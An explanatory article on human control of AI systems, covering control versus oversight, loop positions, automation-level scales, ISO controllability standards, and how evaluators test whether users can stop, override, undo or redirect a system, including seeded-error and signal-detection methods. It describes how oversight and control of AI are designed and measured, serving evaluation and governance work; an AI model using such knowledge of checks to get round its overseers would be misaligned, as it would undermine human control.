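# Human control of AI systems: how much control users have, how good the feedback is, and whether operators are trained

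## What does it mean for a user to control an AI system, and where do the three criteria come from?

Human control of an AI system is a person's ability to direct, correct, override or stop it, so that the outcome follows that person's decision. Regulators rely on this control as a safeguard, usually calling it "human oversight", and anyone who assesses an AI system needs a way to tell whether the control is real. One published set of criteria covers how much control users have, how good they judge the feedback to be, and whether they have been trained to operate the system.

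A bank might use an AI system to process loan applications and recommend approval or refusal, and have a loan officer review each recommendation before the bank replies to the applicant. The officer is the system's *user*, or *operator*, the more usual word in professional settings. The bank is the *deployer* because it put the system to use and assigned the officer to run it. The *provider* is the company that developed the system and put it on the market. The applicant is the person affected, and may never see the system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, take the provider and deployer roles from the European Union's AI Act and argue that they are useful outside the law too. They are useful in the loan example because the provider and the bank both shape the officer's control before the first application arrives. The provider decides whether to build in a way to reject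 a recommendation, and the bank decides how many files the officer has to clear in an hour.

Many users have no such post. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that much of the checking of commercial chatbots falls to their users. Providers disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information.

### Control and oversight

Suppose the loan officer can reject a recommendation before the bank acts on it, and a compliance team reads a sample of last month's decisions. People would ordinarily call both human oversight, but only the officer can change what happens to today's applicant.

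In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as the technical and operational measures people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or takes place at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give someone an incentive to avoid the next one. Under these definitions, the officer has control and the compliance team has oversight. The distinction comes partly from research on company boards, where one definition of control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

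The distinction between control and oversight isn't always clear. Some oversight aims at prevention, such as an alarm that alerts staff to an odd run of approvals, but Manheim and Homewood note that preventive oversight needs a control to act through. The alarm only protects people if someone can hold the approvals back. Manheim and Homewood also concede that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with a human quality inspector at the end could be an automated process under outside oversight or a single system that includes a person, and the bank could be classified either way too.

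Other authors use "oversight" more broadly. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) includes taking over manually, overwriting bad outputs and stopping the system. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, also count interfering in a system's operation as oversight, alongside observing and interpreting it. Under this broad usage, if a bank reports that it has human oversight, a reader can't tell whether anyone is able to change a decision in time, which is what matters most here. It is therefore safer to use *human oversight* for watching and reviewing, with or without the power to change a decision in time, and *human control* for that power.

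### In, on and over the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human *in the loop* approves each decision, a human *on the loop* monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

Baum and Laux think the spatial metaphor obscures more than it reveals, and they replace the first two positions with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If loan applications wait while the loan officer is at lunch, the officer is in the loop. If the system's recommendations go out to applicants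 anyway, the officer is on the loop at best. A manager over the loop, who sets the lending criteria and reads the monthly figures, could be away all week without delaying any applications.

To control a decision, a user must be able to intervene before it takes effect, however long ago the system made it. Suppose a bank's system decides on applications overnight and the bank sends the letters at nine. An officer who can pull a letter at half past eight can still stop the decision, but someone who reads the same file at ten can only influence future decisions.

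Researchers use these labels differently, so the lunch question is more reliable than the labels. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin, 2022) places a human "on the loop" when that person evaluates the system's decisions before anyone implements them. If the evaluation is compulsory, Baum and Laux would call it a gate, and therefore "in the loop". Kowald and colleagues use "in the loop" for people who *can* intervene in a system's decisions, which would also cover a switch. They add a "human in command", who decides when and how to use the system.

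A gate gives the most control in principle, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of every decision as the slowest arrangement, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a human only as a formality, with no real provision for that human's judgment. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on everything provides no oversight despite being in the loop, and that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better. They also see a conflict in the loan officer's role, because the officer is part of the process and is also supposed to catch its errors. This invites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. As evidence they cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions,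 and in some cases made them worse or less fair, even though a human formally made every decision.

The same worry arises in law. In the SCHUFA case, which Baum and Laux mention, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, so involving a human later doesn't guarantee that a human made the decision.

### Control as a circuit

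The officer's position alone therefore does little to establish whether they have control. The system must inform the officer, the officer must understand the information and decide, and the officer's command must take effect. If any of these steps fails, the officer loses control. For example, an officer with an excellent display can only watch if there is no way to reject a recommendation. Even an officer who can reject any recommendation has to guess whether to do so if the display shows only the word "refuse".

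Manheim and Homewood find the same dependence in control theory, the engineering discipline, where controlling a system depends on knowing the system and getting enough feedback from it. They add that no human can control a system as it runs if harm arrives faster than a person can understand the situation and react. This is why engineers control fuel injector pumps by fixed limits set in advance.

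"Feedback" is ambiguous because it can mean information going either way between a person and a system. In control theory, it is what the system returns to whoever controls it. In machine learning, it is very often what the user gives the system, such as a rating or a corrected label. The two uses probably have a historical explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's input helps train the model. A pilot in the loop depends mainly on information from the machine, while a data annotator provides information to it.

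Feedback between the user and the system goes in two directions. *Corrections* go from the user to the system and are meant to change what it does. *Status information* goes from the system to the user and covers what the system is doing, its level of confidence and what has gone wrong. The loan screen gives status information when it displays a recommendation along with the system's confidence in it. The officer makes a correction when they mark a refusal as wrong because the system misread the applicant's income, and the system uses that mark in later cases.

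*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes an email sorter called EluciDebug that gives users status information and a way to correct the system on the same screen. It displays the words it uses to separate work emails from personal ones and how much each word counts. Users can then raise or lower a word's weight directly, which is a much more precise correction than relabelling a message and hoping the model learns the right thing from it. According to Teso and colleagues, explanations let users understand the system, and that understanding lets them supply useful corrections. One of the design principles they list is that the system should make clear to users what effect their corrections have had.

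With the terms separated, each criterion has a place.

| Part of the circuit | In the loan case | What an assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs the user | The screen shows the recommendation, the reasons for it and the system's confidence | Quality of status information |
| The user understands and decides | The officer weighs the recommendation against the file, knowing where the system tends to go wrong | Operator training |
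| The command takes effect | The officer's decision replaces the recommendation, and a correction changes later ones | Level of control, and the effect of corrections |

The fit is good but incomplete. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to the last row of the table, and epistemic access to the first two. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the middle row, but training doesn't guarantee them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved could have a clear screen, good training and a working override, and still approve every loan. None of the three criteria would detect this problem with incentives. Manheim and Homewood list aligned incentives, along with training and adequate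 interfaces, among the things that make human control possible.

### The review behind the criteria

The three criteria come from *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which McCormack and Bendechache of the University of Galway collected the criteria that people use to evaluate trustworthy AI. Their search returned 971 results, and 63 publications were included in the core findings. They sorted the criteria under the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI, which include transparency, privacy and accountability. The criteria for control belong to the principle of human agency and oversight.

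In their review, McCormack and Bendechache took the three criteria from sources with quite different purposes. User control and perceived feedback quality come from a study by Guo and colleagues (2022) of people interacting with a machine-learning system. Training comes from Chaudhry and colleagues and from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. McCormack and Bendechache also add the ability to stop the system, which protects everyone still in the queue, while overriding a recommendation changes the outcome for one applicant.

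The training criterion looks less solid when traced to its source. Chaudhry and colleagues were writing mainly about transparency in educational software, not control. Their long checklist for companies that sell AI tools to schools says that for a tool to count as transparent to teachers and parents, the human in the loop must, among other things, receive a training session on the tool's weaknesses and where it can go wrong. The checklist also covers whether the company has set one threshold below which a human must attend to the system and another below which the system should stop working. These requirements are sensible, and the one on training is unusually specific about content. But the evidence for them is the researchers' experience developing a tool for a training organisation, plus interviews with 18 people: nine educators, five specialists in educational technology and four AI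 practitioners. The interviewees said whether they found the framework useful, but nobody tested whether teachers who had attended the session caught more of the tool's mistakes.

The feedback criterion has a different problem, which is its ambiguous wording. The review lists both "perceived feedback quality" and "perceived feedback", which could be one measure named twice or two separate measures. "Perceived feedback quality" most likely started out as a question about users' corrections, because the Guo study shares two authors with the overview by Teso and colleagues, where "feedback" generally means what users give to the system. An assessor who found the phrase in a checklist could easily think it meant status information from the system and ask users a completely different question. A system can be strong on one kind of feedback and useless on the other, so it makes sense to ask about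 each separately.

"Perceived" control may also differ from actual control, because the score records what users say about the system. A loan officer may feel firmly in charge of a system whose recommendations the officer has never rejected.

McCormack and Bendechache acknowledge that researchers have done little work on scoring metrics for this principle. In a companion paper, they found that most methods for evaluating trustworthy AI are still conceptual, which they read as a sign of an immature field. They also found that fairness and compliance already had a number of automated or partly automated methods. Kowald and colleagues gathered 183 publications on six requirements of trustworthy AI, of which 20 dealt with human agency and oversight, the fewest for any requirement, and 47 dealt with transparency and explainability. Their selection wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so the exact numbers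 don't mean much, but the overall pattern agrees with McCormack and Bendechache's review.

Manheim and Homewood likewise call metrics for meaningful oversight rudimentary, but where nothing better exists, they suggest a simple one, which multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the bank's staff review half of the system's decisions, notice 60% of the errors in that half, and correct 90% of the errors they notice. If errors are spread evenly, the staff correct $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.27$, or about a quarter, of the system's errors. Nearly three in four errors would remain, even though the bank could truthfully report that trained staff with full power to override were reviewing its AI system.

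## How is a user's level of control graded?

A user's *level of control* is a step on a scale that describes how much of a task the user decides and how much the system decides. Engineers have used such scales since the 1970s, usually with numbered steps. A higher number usually means more automation and less control for the user. Two users who both have "full power to override" a system can have very different levels of control. One loan officer might pick from several possible decisions that the system lists, while another has ten minutes to block a refusal before the system sends it.

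### From ten levels to four functions

The most influential scale comes from research on underwater robots. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could work, and nobody could build a robot to do unfamiliar jobs on the seabed by itself. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person at the surface and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle and its mechanical arm, and described ten levels of control.

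At level 1, the person makes every decision. At level 2, the computer works out the options, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the whole job without waiting for anyone. It always reports to the person at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and chooses what to report at level 9. At level 10, it also chooses whether to do the job.

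Levels 5 and 6 correspond to Baum and Laux's gate and switch, respectively. The ten numbers don't measure a single quantity. By level 7, the user can no longer stop a mistake, so moving to level 9 only reduces their status information, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

A single level also has to describe a whole job, even when the computer does some parts alone and has no role in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and gives each its own level. A bank's system could collect a loan applicant's records and estimate the risk of default without help, suggest a decision that the officer can ignore, and leave the officer to write the letter. Its level of automation would be high for gathering and analysis,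 lower for deciding, and at the bottom of the scale for acting.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and to what extent. They point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They therefore advise designers to consider first how a given level of automation would affect operators' workload, skills and situational awareness, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

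The best-known scale is the one for cars from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the driver can stop watching in certain conditions but must take over when the car requests it. At level 4, the car can reach safety by itself if nobody takes over, as long as it is in the conditions it was designed for. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, cites the SAE levels as an example of how a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice. The levels suit that purpose partly because each one defines the driver's duty, although a duty to take over doesn't guarantee that the driver will be able to.

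### Grading by the user's role

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little instruction between steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user.

| Level and role of the user | Who does the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and works, and the agent helps on request | Decide every step; the agent takes no action without the user's request or approval |
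| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work | Edit the plan and the agent's output, or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences | Pause the agent, comment and request changes, often with no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve, reject, or supply something missing, such as a password |
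| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

To show how the levels differ, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same at every level. An operator opens the web browser and gets suggestions for search terms. A collaborator learns that the agent has hit a paywall and decides whether the article is worth paying for. A consultant reads the agent's plan and asks it to drop the statistics until the research questions are settled. An approver also sees the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for comments. Before writing the report, the agent might ask a consultant what the report should be like, but it would ask an approver only to confirm a format it had already picked. An observer just receives the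 finished report.

Since the agent's abilities stay the same in this example, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose the level, and that a more capable agent need not give its user less control. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator would be highly autonomous if it ran all day without supervision, but it wouldn't be very dangerous.

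Their method for finding an agent's level is less convincing. In an "assisted evaluation", the evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the tasks with more and more user involvement until the agent succeeds. This measures how much help the agent needs, not how much control the user has. An agent with a takeover button might finish every task unaided and be graded level 5, even though by definition the user of a level 5 agent has only an off-switch.

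Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the user with the most control, though elsewhere in the field it means anyone who runs a system professionally. Their "consultant" is also a user. In the scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside theirs, the consultant is the AI, which takes a substantive role only when a human invokes it. An agent described as working "at consultant level" could therefore be one that waits for its user or one that leads the work. Feng and colleagues also count anyone or anything that issues the initial request as a user, including another AI agent, so the approver in a level 4 system may not be a person.

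### Controllability in the ISO standards

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), an international standard that sets out a quality model for AI systems, treats control as a property of the system. It defines *user controllability* as the degree to which a user can "appropriately intervene" in the system's functioning "in a timely manner". It defines a separate property, *intervenability*, as the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. Neither definition divides these degrees into levels.

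The technical specification TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. These conditions correspond to the first and last parts of the circuit in the loan example, but neither covers the middle part, whether the officer understands what is on the screen.

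TS 8200 also defines terms for describing control. A *control point* is a part of the system's interface, such as a switch, where someone can apply a control. *Engagement* is taking over a set of control points, and *disengagement* is releasing them. A system is in an *out of control state* when it can no longer receive or execute instructions, for example because its connection has failed, even if it is still doing what its user wants.

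The controller in TS 8200 is an "authorized human or another external agent", a deliberately open definition. A program that monitors a trading system and shuts it down after heavy losses could meet both conditions. The trading system would then be controllable without a human controlling it, so an assessor who relies on the ISO definition also has to establish who or what the controller is.

The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, which the European standards body CEN has circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, keeps the definition of user controllability word for word. It adds the terms "controller", "control point" and "engagement of control", and refers readers to TS 8200 for a description of controllability. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026. In mid-2026 ISO/IEC still listed the draft as under development, so the 2023 edition of 25059 remained in force. ISO/IEC then listed TS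 8200 in its first edition.

### Grading an email assistant

A manager of rented flats might want an AI assistant to sort incoming email, draft replies and send them. The table grades two possible assistants on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for each of the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues. Sorting is the analysis, drafting is the decision about what to reply, and sending is the action. The ten levels fit gathering and sorting a little awkwardly, but well enough for the comparison.

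| Function | Assistant A | Level | Assistant B | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads every new message and reports what it has read | 7 | Sees only the messages that the manager forwards | 1 |
| Sorting | Files each message, then reports where it went | 7 | Suggests a priority, which the manager can ignore | 4 |
| Drafting | Offers one draft for the manager to use or rewrite | 4 | Settles the text and shows it to the manager afterwards | 7 |
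| Sending | Leaves sending to the manager | 1 | Sends the reply, then reports it | 7 |

Assistants A and B have the same average level, 4.75, and the same highest level, 7, even though A only drafts replies and B sends them. (Averaging the levels is dubious anyway, because the steps between them may not be equal in size.) Suppose a tenant writes to ask how much notice they would have to give, and the assistant misreads this as notice to leave. Assistant A puts a reply accepting the notice in the drafts folder, where it stays until the manager deletes it. Assistant B sends the acceptance to the tenant. The wrong draft takes up a minute of the manager's time, but sending it could start a legal dispute.

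Assistant A also has a weakness. If it files a report of a gas leak among the newsletters, the manager may not see it until the evening. Full control over every reply doesn't help with a message the manager hasn't read. The level of control over sorting therefore matters too, though for a different reason, and an assessor would want to see all four levels.

Grading by role has the same problem. The manager is an operator when choosing which messages to forward to assistant B, but close to an observer when assistant B sends the replies, so a single role for the whole product would be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

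### Objections to levels

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that any single scale assumes more automation means less human control. In work published in 2020, he puts the two on separate axes. A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with very little automation. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control, because a person couldn't react in time. A phone camera ranks high on both because it sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, while its owner chooses what to photograph and when, and can adjust the settings. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for this combination, which has no place on a single scale, where the only direction of progress is towards full automation.

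The camera is a good counterexample largely because the automation and the owner decide different things. When both could make the same decision, some of the trade-off between automation and human control returns. For example, a reply to a tenant either waits for the manager's approval or it doesn't. Shneiderman's argument is therefore stronger against a single grade for a whole system than against a grade for one function. Assistant A is roughly what he recommends, since it automates much of the gathering and sorting but leaves a person in complete control of sending.

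In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues make a more radical criticism, arguing that levels misdescribe joint work. A scale treats a task as a fixed amount of work to divide between person and machine, so the person no longer has to do whatever the machine takes on. In practice, people and machines depend on each other as they work, and automating one part of a task creates new work elsewhere. The manager who uses assistant B no longer writes replies, but now has to read the sent folder before phoning a tenant, a chore that doesn't appear at any level.

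An example in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) shows why dividing even a single function between a person and an AI system can be misleading. In emergency care, an algorithm might use health data to predict the resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more. The prediction is better when both the algorithm and the staff contribute, and it is hard to see what calling the information gathering 60% automated would add.

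Experiments give the critics some support. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* studied people running a simulated control task and found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. A scale would put joint generation between the other two, so a reader could not have predicted this result from its position. Automating the choice among options reduced people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but barely improved performance.

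Defenders of levels reply that they are design aids, and that critics mistake them for a theory of how people and machines work together. This fits what the originators wrote. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and his group had already distinguished *sharing* control, where person and computer work on the same task at once, from *trading* it, where one hands the task to the other, in the 1970s. Feng and colleagues likewise offer their sketches of the five roles as descriptions, not as the best designs. The experiment on generating options also supports the defenders' view, because the researchers could only discover the problem by varying the level and comparing the results.

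The reply works for designers. Someone building an email assistant has to decide whether it will wait for approval before sending, and the difference between levels 5 and 6 makes that choice clear. The reply doesn't cover other uses of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five roles of Feng and colleagues as part of a risk rating, on the principle that higher levels call for more rigorous governance. Feng and colleagues themselves describe a case where this would go wrong. One agent can earn money entirely by itself, and another can do so only after its user clicks to approve. The agents are at different levels, but if approval takes only a click, their risks are much the same. Schrills and Franke identify the underlying gap when they write that existing models can describe a system's design but fall short in showing how the design affects people's behaviour.

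### Time, authority and undoing

Even when every function is assigned the correct level, the levels omit some facts that affect control, such as how long the user has to intervene. In Sheridan and Verplank's original wording, a level 6 computer informs the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action, while in the version that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000, the person has a "restricted time" to veto it. A system that allows a day for objections and one that allows four seconds are both at level 6. The ISO definition of user controllability requires timely intervention, but what counts as timely depends on the task, and an evaluator has to test whether real users can intervene in time.

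Taking control can use up some of that time. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing an undersea arm that would follow a recorded series of movements, such as unscrewing a nut, until the operator pulled on the control stick to take over. By then the remote arm had moved but the control arm in the operator's hand had not, so the operator had to resolve the mismatch before continuing. TS 8200 treats this as a general problem. It has designers estimate the resources needed to transfer control and warns of uncertainty on both sides during the handover.

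The scales also leave out authority. Two loan officers might use identical level 5 systems, which act only on the officer's approval, but if one of them needs a supervisor's signature for every rejection, that officer has much less control. TS 8200 does include authority in its definition of a controller, who must be "authorized". An assessor can't confirm that someone has authority by inspecting the software, and would have to read the bank's procedures or ask the officers what happens when they say no.

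Finally, none of the scales grades an action by whether the user can undo it. The role of approver comes closest, since the agent is meant to get the user's agreement before consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have trouble recognising them. The manager of the flats can drag a misfiled message back to the inbox a week later, but Gmail gives users at most thirty seconds to take back an email, by holding it for that long before sending it. After that, an emergency off-switch would stop assistant B from emailing more tenants but would not retrieve the email already sent to the first.

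## How can an evaluator test whether users can take control?

Even if the manager of the flats has an emergency off-switch for assistant B, someone has to run a test to find out whether the manager would notice a bad reply and reach the switch before the next one goes out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist asks whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had adequate training. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The checklist is much cheaper, but a bank could pass it even if its loan officer approves everything.

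An evaluator also needs to know what would count as success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper uses "oversight" broadly, to include intervening. People can achieve this in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, a person rejects the system's errors and relies on its good outputs so well that the two together outperform either alone.

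The Dagstuhl framework also lists preconditions, most of which match the circuit of information, understanding and action in the loan example. It adds that overseers must have the authority and the will to act, and that the intervention must solve the problem without unacceptable downsides. Gaube and colleagues turned these requirements into a template for documenting who monitors what and who may intervene, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. A template can uncover such a flaw before anything goes wrong, but it can't show whether either overseer would catch a mistake. Gaube and colleagues list the evaluation of oversight among the open problems.

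### Stop, override, undo and redirect drills

An evaluator can test handover with a drill, by creating a situation that calls for intervention, letting a user respond, and checking what the system does next. The user should be someone who normally does the job, working with their usual account and permissions. If an engineer with administrator rights can stop a lending system in five seconds, that is little evidence that a loan officer could. The user also shouldn't know when the drill will happen, because people who are waiting for a fault tend to notice it faster.

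In a *stop drill*, the evaluator could send forty test messages to a copy of assistant B and make its tenth reply include another tenant's bank details. The manager has to notice the leak and stop the assistant. The evaluator then counts the replies that go out after the stop command, because queued emails may still be sending when the screen shows "stopped". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act refers to a halt "in a safe state", so the evaluator could also check what the assistant left half done, such as a viewing that it entered in the calendar but never confirmed with the tenant.

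In an *override drill*, a loan officer rejects the AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan, and the evaluator follows the case to the letter the applicant would receive. If the letter is still a refusal, the override changed only what is on the screen.

In an *undo drill*, the user tries to reverse an action the system has already taken, and the evaluator lists whatever remains of it. If assistant B's email to a tenant can't be recalled, the evaluator has identified an action that needs a check beforehand.

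A *redirect drill* tests whether a user can change what the system is doing without stopping it. Partway through the forty messages, the manager might tell assistant B that one of the flats is no longer available. The evaluator then reads every later reply, especially any that the assistant drafted before the instruction and sent after it.

Users cannot fix some faults themselves. *Secure human oversight of AI* lists calling in other people, such as developers who can adapt the system, as a possible intervention. A thorough evaluator might therefore have the manager phone the provider on a Friday evening to check whether help is available outside office hours.

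In each drill, the user has to finish before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the harm, and $t_{\text{act}}$ includes the time the system takes to carry out the command. Suppose the bank's system wrongly refuses a batch of applicants overnight, a warning appears at eight, and the letters go out at nine. An officer who takes 20 minutes to notice the warning, 15 to decide and 5 to stop the letters has 20 minutes to spare.

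The share of drills that users complete in time is more informative than the average time, because an average can hide failures. If the officer has a meeting one morning a week and doesn't see the warning until ten to nine, that morning's letters go out, even if the officer is quick on other days. Recording the three times separately also helps to show where delays occur. Users who are slow to notice may need a better alert, while users who are slow to act may lack a permission.

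### Seeded errors and signal detection

Drills usually begin with an obvious fault, but a wrong recommendation can look much like a right one. To test whether users notice wrong recommendations, evaluators place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among a system's genuine outputs. A bank could alter some of the recommendations in old loan files with known outcomes and give the files to its officers. It would have to keep their decisions from affecting real applicants. It would also need a reliable answer key, which is harder to make for some errors than others. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an evaluator who seeds "unfair" recommendations has to choose a definition first.

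A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so the number of errors caught is not enough to measure performance. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, deals with this problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight. Every recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look suspicious too. The reviewer overrides any recommendation that exceeds a threshold of suspicion. Performance then depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

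An evaluator can estimate both from two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $z(0.1) \approx -1.28$. The formulas are:

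$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

The first quantity, $d'$, measures *sensitivity*. It is zero for a reviewer who overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often, and rises as the reviewer gets better at telling them apart. The second, $c$, is the *criterion*, or threshold. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to override and negative when the reviewer overrides readily.

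Suppose two loan officers each review the same 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 9 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Total overrides | 15 | 54 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | $0.25 - (-1.28) \approx 1.53$ | $1.28 - 0 \approx 1.28$ |
| Criterion, $c$ | $-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 1.28) \approx 0.51$ | $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1.28 + 0) \approx -0.64$ |

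Reviewer B is worse than A at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but catches more errors because B overrides half of all recommendations, more than three times as often as A. A bank that counted overrides would mistakenly conclude that B is the better overseer. If B overrode only 9 correct recommendations, as A does, the theory predicts that B would catch 5 of the errors, one fewer than A.

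The bank's choice of reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Each recommendation is either to approve or to refuse, so overriding a correct one creates a mistake. With no review, the bank makes 10 mistakes. Reviewer A misses 4 of these and adds 9, for a total of 13, while Reviewer B misses 1 and adds 45, for a total of 46. If all mistakes are equally bad, the bank would do better without either reviewer. A is better than no review if a missed error does more than one and a half times the harm of a needless override, and B is better than A if it does more than twelve times the harm. The test doesn't measure these harms, so an evaluator has to ask what each mistake would do to an applicant and to the bank.

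Ten seeded errors are also far too few to rank two reviewers. The gap in $d'$ between A and B could easily be due to chance, and confirming a difference that small would take hundreds of seeded errors.

### Rare errors

A system in daily use may be wrong much less often than one time in ten, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because it is hard to stay attentive. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often involves long periods of passive monitoring, which people are poorly suited to.

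Signal detection theory provides another reason, which would apply even to a reviewer who never got tired. Suppose a reviewer has A's sensitivity and wants to make as few total mistakes as possible. If half of all recommendations were wrong, the best threshold would catch about 78% of the errors. If a tenth were wrong, the best threshold would catch about 25%, and if one in a hundred were wrong, only about 1%. The reviewer is equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in all three cases. But when almost every recommendation is right, even a suspicious-looking one is probably right, so overriding it makes sense only if a missed error would be much worse than a needless override.

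Evaluators must trade realism against sample size when they decide how many errors to plant. If they make 10% of recommendations wrong in a system that normally errs 1% of the time, reviewers may learn to expect errors and will probably catch a larger share of them than in ordinary work. If they keep to 1%, they need 10,000 recommendations to test 100 errors. A bank could spread the planted errors over many months of normal work and warn its staff that some files are tests without revealing which. The warning may make staff more careful, which would distort the measurement but benefit applicants, at least while the testing continued.

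### Measuring reliance and automation bias

A reviewer may miss an error because the system's output led them away from a correct judgment, or because they would have made the same mistake without it. Only the first is automation bias, and hit rates don't distinguish between the two.

To separate the two, researchers ask people for a decision before showing them the system's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this first decision. *Switch fraction* is how often people switch to the AI's answer, and *weight of advice* is how far they move a numerical answer towards the AI's. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answer.

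Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, bring in correctness. They leave out cases where the person's first decision matches the advice, because such cases don't reveal whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. From the remaining cases they calculate two ratios:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right}}$$

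$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept a correct decision}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong}}$$

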